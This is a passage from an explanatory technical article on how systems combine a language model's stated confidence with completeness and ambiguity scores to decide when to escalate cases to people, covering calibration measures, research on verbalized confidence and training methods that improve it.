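# Combining a language model's stated confidence with completeness and ambiguity scores to decide when to escalate

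## Escalation rules and the scores behind them

Escalation means handing a case to a person instead of acting on an automated system's answer. Organisations now use language models to assess insurance applications, moderate posts, sort security alerts and label software bugs. Many of these systems have an escalation rule to determine which cases a person must see. The rule usually computes a score for each case and escalates those that score below a fixed number, called the escalation threshold.

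In the simplest form of the rule, described in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the model makes a prediction, estimates the probability that it is right, and escalates if the estimate is below a threshold. A system that escalates too little spreads its errors at scale, and one that escalates everything saves nobody any work. If the estimate really is a probability, the best threshold can be calculated from the harm an error does and the value of a person's time.

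The score can be as simple as high, medium or low. Automations on the software platform GitHub use this scale to rate their confidence in each change when they label, assign or close reported issues. By default, changes rated high take effect immediately and the rest wait for approval, according to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*.

Designers add other signals to a model's stated confidence because it is often too high and may not reflect problems such as a missing document or an ambiguous request. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that uses the model's reported confidence alongside flags for missing evidence and for gaps in the moderation policy. A second model combines these signals into one estimate, and a threshold on that estimate determines whether to trust the first model's output or escalate the case. The signals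 are reduced to one number because the decision has only two outcomes. A single number also lets staff sort a queue easily and tighten the rule by moving one threshold.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge calls for a search or a handover, and a single number cannot show which applies. Whoever receives an escalated claim with a combined score of 0.65 still has to find out what is wrong with it.

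### Two documented designs

Layerup sells an AI agent for insurance underwriting, and its customer documentation, *Confidence engine*, explains how the agent combines several signals into one composite score. The engine scores five domains: whether the insurer's written procedure covers the facts, how well the software could read the documents, whether the documents agree with one another, how uncertain the model's reasoning looks, and whether outside records match the file. It takes a weighted total, starting from a maximum of 100 and subtracting penalties for each problem it finds. The documentation's sample case scores 72, after penalties that include 22 points for a mismatch in the applicant's income, which is 142,000 on a tax return and 118,500 in the employer's letter.

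The total then falls into one of three tiers. With the example settings, a score of 90 or more lets the recommendation through without mandatory review, 75 to 89 puts the case in a queue for optional review, and anything lower goes to a senior underwriter. If the agent cannot evaluate a material fact at all, for example because a document is missing, the case escalates whatever its score.

Most of this scoring is addition and subtraction, but Layerup uses multiplication for foreign-language documents. It states that 90% accuracy in text recognition and 90% in translation compound to an effective confidence of about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which treats the two kinds of error as independent. Elsewhere in the same engine, Layerup accounts for correlated penalties, as when a badly scanned income document also conflicts with another source. A "cascade multiplier" then makes the joint penalty larger than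 the sum of the individual penalties.

Triage Warden, an open-source platform for sorting security incidents, adjusts its confidence score by fixed amounts. According to its *Confidence Scoring* page, a strong match with known threats adds 0.3, a failed authentication check adds 0.2, and having more indicators can add as much as 0.3. Missing data subtracts 0.1 if minor (no sender reputation), 0.2 if moderate (no attachment analysis) and 0.3 if several tools failed. A sample policy quarantines a malicious email automatically at 0.9 and asks for an analyst's approval at 0.7 or below.

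The worked example in that documentation is a phishing email. Its score starts from a base of 0.5 and adds 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. The page gives the total as 1.0, capped at 0.99, but the terms add up to 1.65. The error matters because, in a case like this one, the completeness penalty can't change the final score. If several tools had failed but the evidence were the same, the largest penalty for missing data would lower the sum to 1.35, the cap would still reduce it to 0.99, and the email would be quarantined without human review.

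Triage Warden's developers also publish a table in which a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to about 90% correct verdicts, 0.8 to about 80%, and so on. They offer no data for it, though they recommend tracking accuracy by confidence level. Layerup lists three checks that a new configuration must pass, all of which compare the new scores with an earlier baseline. These checks would catch a score that drifts but not one that was wrong from the start. Both descriptions show what people build, but neither is evidence that the final score means what a reader would take it to mean.

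Other systems combine their scores differently. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) multiplies a quality score by 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the evaluating model's stated confidence. Those multipliers were chosen to give the desired size of penalty. ruvllm's open-source *Confidence-Based Revision (If-or-Else Pattern)* takes a weighted sum in which completeness counts for a quarter, and a result below 0.7 triggers a rewrite with no person involved.

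### A claim that scores 0.648

A small invented case will serve from here on. An insurer uses an assistant, built on a language model, that reads claims and recommends payment or refusal. For one claim the assistant recommends payment. Asked how likely it is to be right, the model answers 0.90; this is its verbalized confidence. Four of the five documents the insurer requires are in the file, which gives a completeness score of 0.80. A separate check rates the ambiguity of the claim at 0.10, which gives a clarity score of 0.90, where 1 would mean that the claim has a single reading. The system multiplies:

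0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648

The insurer has set its escalation threshold at 0.75, so the claim goes to a person. Using the model's stated confidence alone, the insurer would not have escalated it.

The score of 0.648 is the product of three different kinds of number, and falling between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. The first factor is offered as the probability that the recommendation is right. The second is the share of documents present. Nobody has observed that claims with four out of five documents come out right 80% of the time, and the missing document could be as minor as a duplicate receipt or as important as the police report. The third is a rating on a scale that someone chose.

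We can still give 0.648 a meaning by checking it against outcomes. If the recommendations were right for close to 64.8% of the claims that scored about 0.648, the number works as a probability, however it was calculated.

### Calibration

That test is the definition of calibration. Write *S* for the score and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated if

E[*Y* | *S*] = *S*

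The left side is the average of *Y* among cases with a given score. Since *Y* is always 0 or 1, this average is the fraction of right answers. Among cases scored 0.8, 80% must be right, and the fraction must likewise match every other score. The definition applies to groups of cases, so a single case cannot show whether a score meets it.

Averaging both sides over all cases gives a quick check: the mean of a calibrated score must equal the base rate, the share of all cases that the model gets right. A plausible formula can fail this check by a wide margin. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes a Cisco system that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. Its composite score is a weighted sum of three signals: whether the cited evidence exists and supports the verdict, whether repeated runs agree, and whether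 a second model agrees. Over 103 cases the score ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, with a mean of 0.293, while the full system gave the right diagnosis about 96% of the time. The system's rule is to escalate any case scoring below 0.70, which, applied as written, would have sent all 103 cases to a person.

Henry and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a prompt that lowered the evidence score, and they now interpret the composite score as a sign of how difficult a recording is. That interpretation may well be right, but difficulty is different from the chance of an error, and a threshold of 0.70 for difficulty has no obvious meaning.

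### Discrimination

A score can also fail by giving right and wrong answers the same number. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The table below shows how three different scores rate the same ten imaginary claims. The assistant got six of them right, so the base rate is 0.60.

| Claim | Answer | Constant score | Graded score | Inflated score |
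|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated on these claims because it is always 0.60 and 60% of the answers are right. The graded score is calibrated too, since four of the five answers at 0.80 are right and two of the five at 0.40. The inflated score is badly calibrated because every answer at 0.85 is wrong. But every right answer has a higher inflated score than every wrong one, which is not true of the other two scores.

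Three measures put numbers on this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by score, commonly ten of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. For the inflated score, six cases average 0.95 and are all right, and four average 0.85 and are all wrong:

0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.37

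The result depends on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that a different choice can change which of two methods looks better.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, so lower is better. For the graded score, four right answers at 0.80 contribute 0.04 each, the wrong one at 0.80 contributes 0.64, two right answers at 0.40 contribute 0.36 each, and three wrong ones at 0.40 contribute 0.16 each:

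(4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Princeton University's *Methodology* for evaluating AI agents counts each tie as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under the graded score, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

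| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | With a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | all ten claims escalate |
| Graded | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | five pass, four of them right |
| Inflated | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | all ten pass, six of them right |

A constant score equal to the base rate has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that always predicting the overall accuracy pushes ECE toward zero. If *S* always equals the base rate, then knowing *S* adds no information about *Y*, so E[*Y* | *S*] is the overall average of *Y*, which is *S*. Such a score is useless for escalation because any threshold above the base rate sends every case to a person, and any other threshold sends none.

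*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an example of this in an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. The agent's confidence score came from a hand-weighted formula built from the system's own checks. Every answer that reached the scoring stage had already passed those checks, so most answers got the same score, and a standard calibration procedure flattened the scores to a constant. The paper concludes that a constant can be calibrated but can't be used to rank answers. The claims assistant would have the same problem if its intake form refused any claim with a missing document, because completeness would be 1 in every case and could not be used to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

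The Brier score reflects both miscalibration and failure to separate easy cases from hard ones, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours it as a single overall measure. However, it ranks the inflated score as worse than the useless constant score (0.29 against 0.24, where lower is better). Murphy's 1973 decomposition explains why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For the inflated score, that is 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24. The reward cancels the base-rate term, leaving only the miscalibration penalty, which a fitted correction could remove. The constant score has no miscalibration penalty but also gets no reward, so no correction can improve it.

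### When the ranking is enough

An insurer with the inflated score could move its threshold to 0.90, and the rule would then catch all four wrong answers and nothing else. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, concludes more generally that a score used for routing by threshold only needs to put the cases in the right order.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. One such transformation, which matters for combining probabilities, is the log odds, the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.75 has 1.10, 0.90 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60 (with natural logarithms). The scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is more than six times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.59.

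However, a ranking is enough only if someone has labelled cases from which to choose the threshold. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a dedicated scoring component with a threshold of 0.53 let 62% of the workload through without review, and those answers were 95% accurate. The paper had to check answers to find that accuracy, because it could not be inferred from the threshold itself. It then confirmed its thresholds on held-out cases, which had not been used to choose them. When the same search was run on the model's own stated score, no answers qualified at any of the three accuracy targets.

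The insurer in the example did no such search. It chose 0.75 because it wanted recommendations to go through only if they had at least a three-in-four chance of being right, which works only if the score is calibrated. The rule is right to hold back claims scoring near 0.648 if their recommendations are correct half the time, but if they are correct nine times in ten, it sends reviewers claims that already meet the insurer's standard.

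## How well calibrated a model's stated confidence is

The first factor in the insurer's score, 0.90, is the confidence the model stated in its reply. A developer gets such a number by asking for it in the prompt. One wording that researchers have used since 2023 asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model generates "0.90" the same way it generates the rest of its reply, without looking up how often similar answers were right.

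### Three sources of a confidence number

A system can ask a model to state its confidence in several ways. The model can give its answer and confidence together, or rate an answer in a second call. It can also list two guesses with a probability for each, and the system keeps the one with the higher probability. The scale can be 0 to 100, 0 to 9, or a set of labels such as low, medium and high.

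A second kind of confidence comes from the probabilities the model uses to generate text. Language models write in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.71. Both measures depend on the exact wording. "Pay the claim" and "approve payment" are the same recommendation, but the model splits probability between them.

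The third method is to run the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs recommend payment, the confidence is 0.7. Free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute required, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

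Stated confidence is popular largely because it takes little compute and is always available. Several commercial services do not return token probabilities (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026), so their customers have to use stated confidence or repeated sampling.

### Early findings

Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) that a model could learn to state its confidence. Their training target for each question was the model's average accuracy on similar questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true and measured the probability of the token "True". They reported good calibration when the question had the right format.

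In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings of their responses stated confidence that was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. By contrast, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that agreement among samples was more reliable than stated confidence, which was usually too high, although more capable models did better.

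### Why comparisons of the methods disagree

Later studies have not settled which method is best. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on product search and one on sorting questions by topic. Stated confidence did best on both calibration and discrimination. The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of predicting the label alone.

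| Method | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.57 | 0.30 | 4.0 |

Agreement is at a disadvantage here because four samples allow only a few different scores. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used ten samples per question in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but had a higher calibration error. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics, after registering their hypotheses and pass marks.

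Their audit also gives a real example of a low calibration error hiding weak discrimination. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, the models were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among samples, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. Always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.202, so sample agreement improved on that by 0.055 and stated confidence by only 0.031. To get the stated confidence, the researchers had converted five verbal labels to probabilities and then recalibrated them. The recalibrated probabilities never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and their ECE was low because they stayed close to the base rate.

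Comparisons with token probability are even more fragile, because they can depend on the text that precedes the answer when its token probability is read. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets, changing only that text and keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. After a bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it did better than the token score after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two measures reversed by more than statistical uncertainty could explain. Some of the disagreement in the literature may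 come from choices like this one, which many papers do not report.

### Answers near the top of the scale

Small models mostly state confidence close to the maximum. Ghosh and colleagues collected 15,000 confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether seven models would state at least 95% confidence in more than 60% of trials. A later paper, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), puts the share of near-maximum ratings for models of this size above 90%. The model it studies, Google's Gemma 3 4B, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55.

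Stated confidence also tends to take only a few distinct values. On one of the film-review datasets, Qwen3-32B used eight different numbers, and more than half of its answers were at exactly 95%. It used 75% and 85% but nothing in between, so every escalation threshold above 75% and up to 85% would send the same cases to a person. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw similar clustering with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

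These gaps cost money when an organisation has an accuracy target. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the reviews left answers that were 97.9% accurate, just short of a 98% target. The next available threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the reviews, so people would have many more cases to check.

Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer-grained scores by combining stated confidence with token probabilities. They average the possible digits in each position, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The score is then 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 0.8 × 5, or 91. On the film reviews this gave 630 or more distinct values, and rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98% accuracy. Averaged over the four tasks, however, the ECE hardly changed (0.234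 against 0.235). The method offers more thresholds to choose from, but it does not improve calibration, and it works only where the service returns token probabilities.

### Dependence on the prompt

If stated confidence measured a stable property of the model, different ways of asking should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

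The inconsistency is clearest in the choice format, because the scoring determines when the model should answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. With probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above two thirds. A model that states a confidence of 90 or more should therefore answer, but it passed in 26.8% of such cases.

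A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the prompt and had the models write only the probability. When a trivia question had several accepted spellings of the answer, the models gave the dataset's preferred form 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. They gave correct answers only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the wrong answer the higher probability. When one model checks another's work, the checker's stated confidence may therefore depend more on phrasing than on whether the answer is right.

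All of these experiments used short questions and open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger or newer models may be more consistent, but a developer would have to test that with the system's own prompt.

### Accuracy signals inside the model

A network can carry information about its errors even when its stated confidence is only weakly linked to its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information with probes. A probe is a simple linear model that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They asked each question 50 times, recorded the fraction of right answers, and trained a probe to predict that fraction. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though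 the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

They then trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state, and compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the part of the activations that tracks accuracy is almost separate from the part that determines the stated confidence.

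The relationship between the directions for confidence and accuracy also changed with the prompt. They were somewhat aligned when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the model solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Most escalation systems request the answer and the rating together to save a model call.

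This result has two caveats. Directions at right angles can still give correlated readings if the activations vary along both at once, so the geometry alone does not prove that stated confidence is uninformative. A probe may also pick up on how hard a question looks rather than on any assessment of the answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. For factual questions, a classifier given only the question's words usually did as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became useful.

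Still, a model's activations can be a much better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. On Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli's main probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used their probes to adjust the activations while the model was writing its confidence, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can't do it.

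### Training with a proper scoring rule

Another remedy is to train the model to state better numbers. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the true probability that a given answer is right, only whether it was. A proper scoring rule gets around this. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated number equals the true probability, so outcomes are enough to train on. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected penalty is

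*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the rest is zero only when *c* = *p*.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied this rule to the tokens that express confidence. The model first answers a question and begins a statement of its confidence. ConfTuner reads the probability it assigns to each number from 0 to 100 and rescales these so that they add up to 1. It then computes the Brier penalty for every number, weights each by its probability, and adds them up. With *q*ᵢ for the probability of stating *i* percent and *y* for the outcome, the loss is

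Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

Suppose the model would state 95% with probability 0.9 and 50% with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.84, if the answer is wrong, and 0.03 if it is right. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which in theory is lowest when the model always states the number closest to the true probability that its answer is right.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several pieces of information. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets covering school mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE before and after training, with the four new datasets averaged.

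| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The improvement carried over to new kinds of question, but it was much smaller there. Llama's error fell by more than 90% on the training dataset and by slightly under half on other datasets. Qwen improved least, and its error on school mathematics barely changed (0.131 before, 0.130 after). Discrimination also improved for all three models.

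Training a model to state its confidence can fail if nearly all the training targets are high. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a confidence target for each question, between 5% and 95%, based on the number of correct answers. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 after training on them.

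Putting the other questions back raised the AUROC to 0.77, but this second attempt was not part of the registered plan. The model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. Answers given at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those given at 95% were right 77% of the time. The second attempt also lowered accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was not in the training data, the AUROC was only 0.62.

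### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning: the model produces several responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Confidence can be part of the reward. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a common choice is

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A wrong answer scores −0.90 if the model states 0.95 confidence and −0.09 if it states 0.30, so the scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. Yet models still mostly state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain why in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). Reinforcement learning rewards only the responses that the model produces, and in the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. They prove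 that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it, so low values get very little reinforcement even where they would be right.

The effect appears on harder questions. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, the success rate of a model trained with this reward fell by 39.1%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

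Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate for that question.
2. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate and its own outcome. If 30 of 50 responses are right, the rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6.
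3. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence on all responses, but it learns the reasoning and the answer only from the right ones.

They mainly trained Qwen3-8B, using mathematics questions, and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight on general knowledge and reasoning. The averages are for one of the five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

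| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination did best on every measure without reducing accuracy. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, the stated confidence was still off by about 18 percentage points on average, and the other four methods were off by between 17 and 19. CalibSFT alone made discrimination worse on those questions. An insurance claim is less like a mathematics problem than most of these test questions were, so a model trained this way would still need checking on claims.

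### Frontier models

Results for small models may not hold for the largest commercial ones, for which there is less evidence. Developers publish few calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine model releases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some, but later releases did not.

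*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable independent results. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. A quarter of the questions were about things a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude used the full range of confidence, and its more confident answers were more often right. It was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question.

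However, five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, though it was newer than several models that beat it. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so not all of these differences are due to calibration.

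Models look less well calibrated on a much harder test, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. Its calibration error is based on each model's stated confidence and is similar to ECE, but gives more weight to large gaps. When the exam first came out, models typically had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors. By late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right with a calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51.

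Claude Opus 4.6, which did very well on ConfidenceBench, has a calibration error of 46 on this exam and got 34.4% of its answers right. The calibration error is high partly because Scale Labs accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, and selecting questions this way makes models look overconfident. A company's ordinary cases aren't selected this way, but the hard cases that an escalation rule has to find may resemble the exam more than they resemble the average case.

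Results on more practical tasks are also mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether statements were faithful to a source text. Newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence, but this measures agreement between two outputs of the same model, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like the small models. In one condition, all 123 answers with a usable rating had a stated confidence of 90 or more. The average confidence was 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. In another condition, where the evidence was buried, 118 of 123 answers had a stated confidence of 90 or more, and 81.4% of those were right. Only one of the other five answers was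 right, so low confidence did point to wrong answers. But escalating every answer below 90 would have caught just 4 of the 26 wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a wider range of stated confidence in the same audit.

### What a formula receives

If a model nearly always states a confidence between 0.90 and 1.00, that factor can change the composite score by only about a tenth. For the insurer's claim, completeness and clarity multiply to 0.72, so the composite score must lie between 0.648 and 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.75. For a complete file with a single reading, any stated confidence of 0.90 or more passes. In both cases, the decision depends only on the other two scores.

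Formulas that use log odds have the opposite problem. They magnify differences near 1, so a model's habit of writing 0.99 rather than 0.95 could outweigh real evidence from other sources.

The confidence scale also depends on the prompt. Switching from percentages to labels, or asking for confidence in a separate call, can change both the scores and how they rank the cases. Kim and Kang advise setting any threshold in the context where the system will use the score. The insurer would therefore need to recheck its threshold after changing the prompt or model, even if the formula stays the same.

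Bias that varies by task is harder to correct than a constant one. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had an expected calibration error of 0.13 on school mathematics and 0.63 on HotpotQA. If both errors are due to overconfidence, a stated confidence of 0.90 corresponds to roughly 77% accuracy on mathematics and 27% on HotpotQA. Subtracting the average error would make the score too low for mathematics and still far too high for HotpotQA. An insurer that handles both windscreen repairs and disputed liability could face the same problem. A completeness score would not solve it, because a difficult claim can have every document in its file.

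## What completeness and ambiguity scores measure

The other two factors in the insurer's score are 0.80 for completeness and 0.90 for clarity. The 0.80 is hard to interpret because systems use completeness scores for at least three different things.

A completeness score can be the probability that the file holds everything the decision needs. Reviewers can test this by checking whether 80% of claims scored 0.80 have nothing missing. The score can also be the share of required fields or documents that are present, which is what the insurer computes. Or it can be a person's or model's rating of how serious the gaps are, where 0.80 means roughly "minor gaps". Only the first of these is a probability, and even that isn't the probability that the recommendation is right.

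### One empty field

A claim form might have nine of its ten fields filled in. If the empty field is the claimant's second phone number, it doesn't affect the decision, but a missing accident date does if the policy expired partway through the month of the accident. Suppose the assistant decides 90% of claims correctly when it has all the information it needs, and 70% of claims like this one with no accident date, because most of those accidents happened before the policy expired.

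| Number | Phone number missing | Accident date missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields filled | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that everything needed is present | 1 | 0 |
| Severity rating (1 = no gap) | perhaps 0.95 | perhaps 0.20 |
| Probability that the recommendation is right | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The share is the same in both columns, so no threshold on it can separate the two claims. The probability of completeness does separate them, but it is 0 for a recommendation that is right 70% of the time. That 70% is the model's residual accuracy, which is how often it is right when information is missing. Multiplying by the probability of completeness treats this accuracy as zero.

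The share of useful documents can also fall with little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave small language models five passages with each question. In one condition, two of the passages were plausible but didn't contain the answer. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 54.9%, compared with 56.9% with the full set, because the remaining passages still contained the answer.

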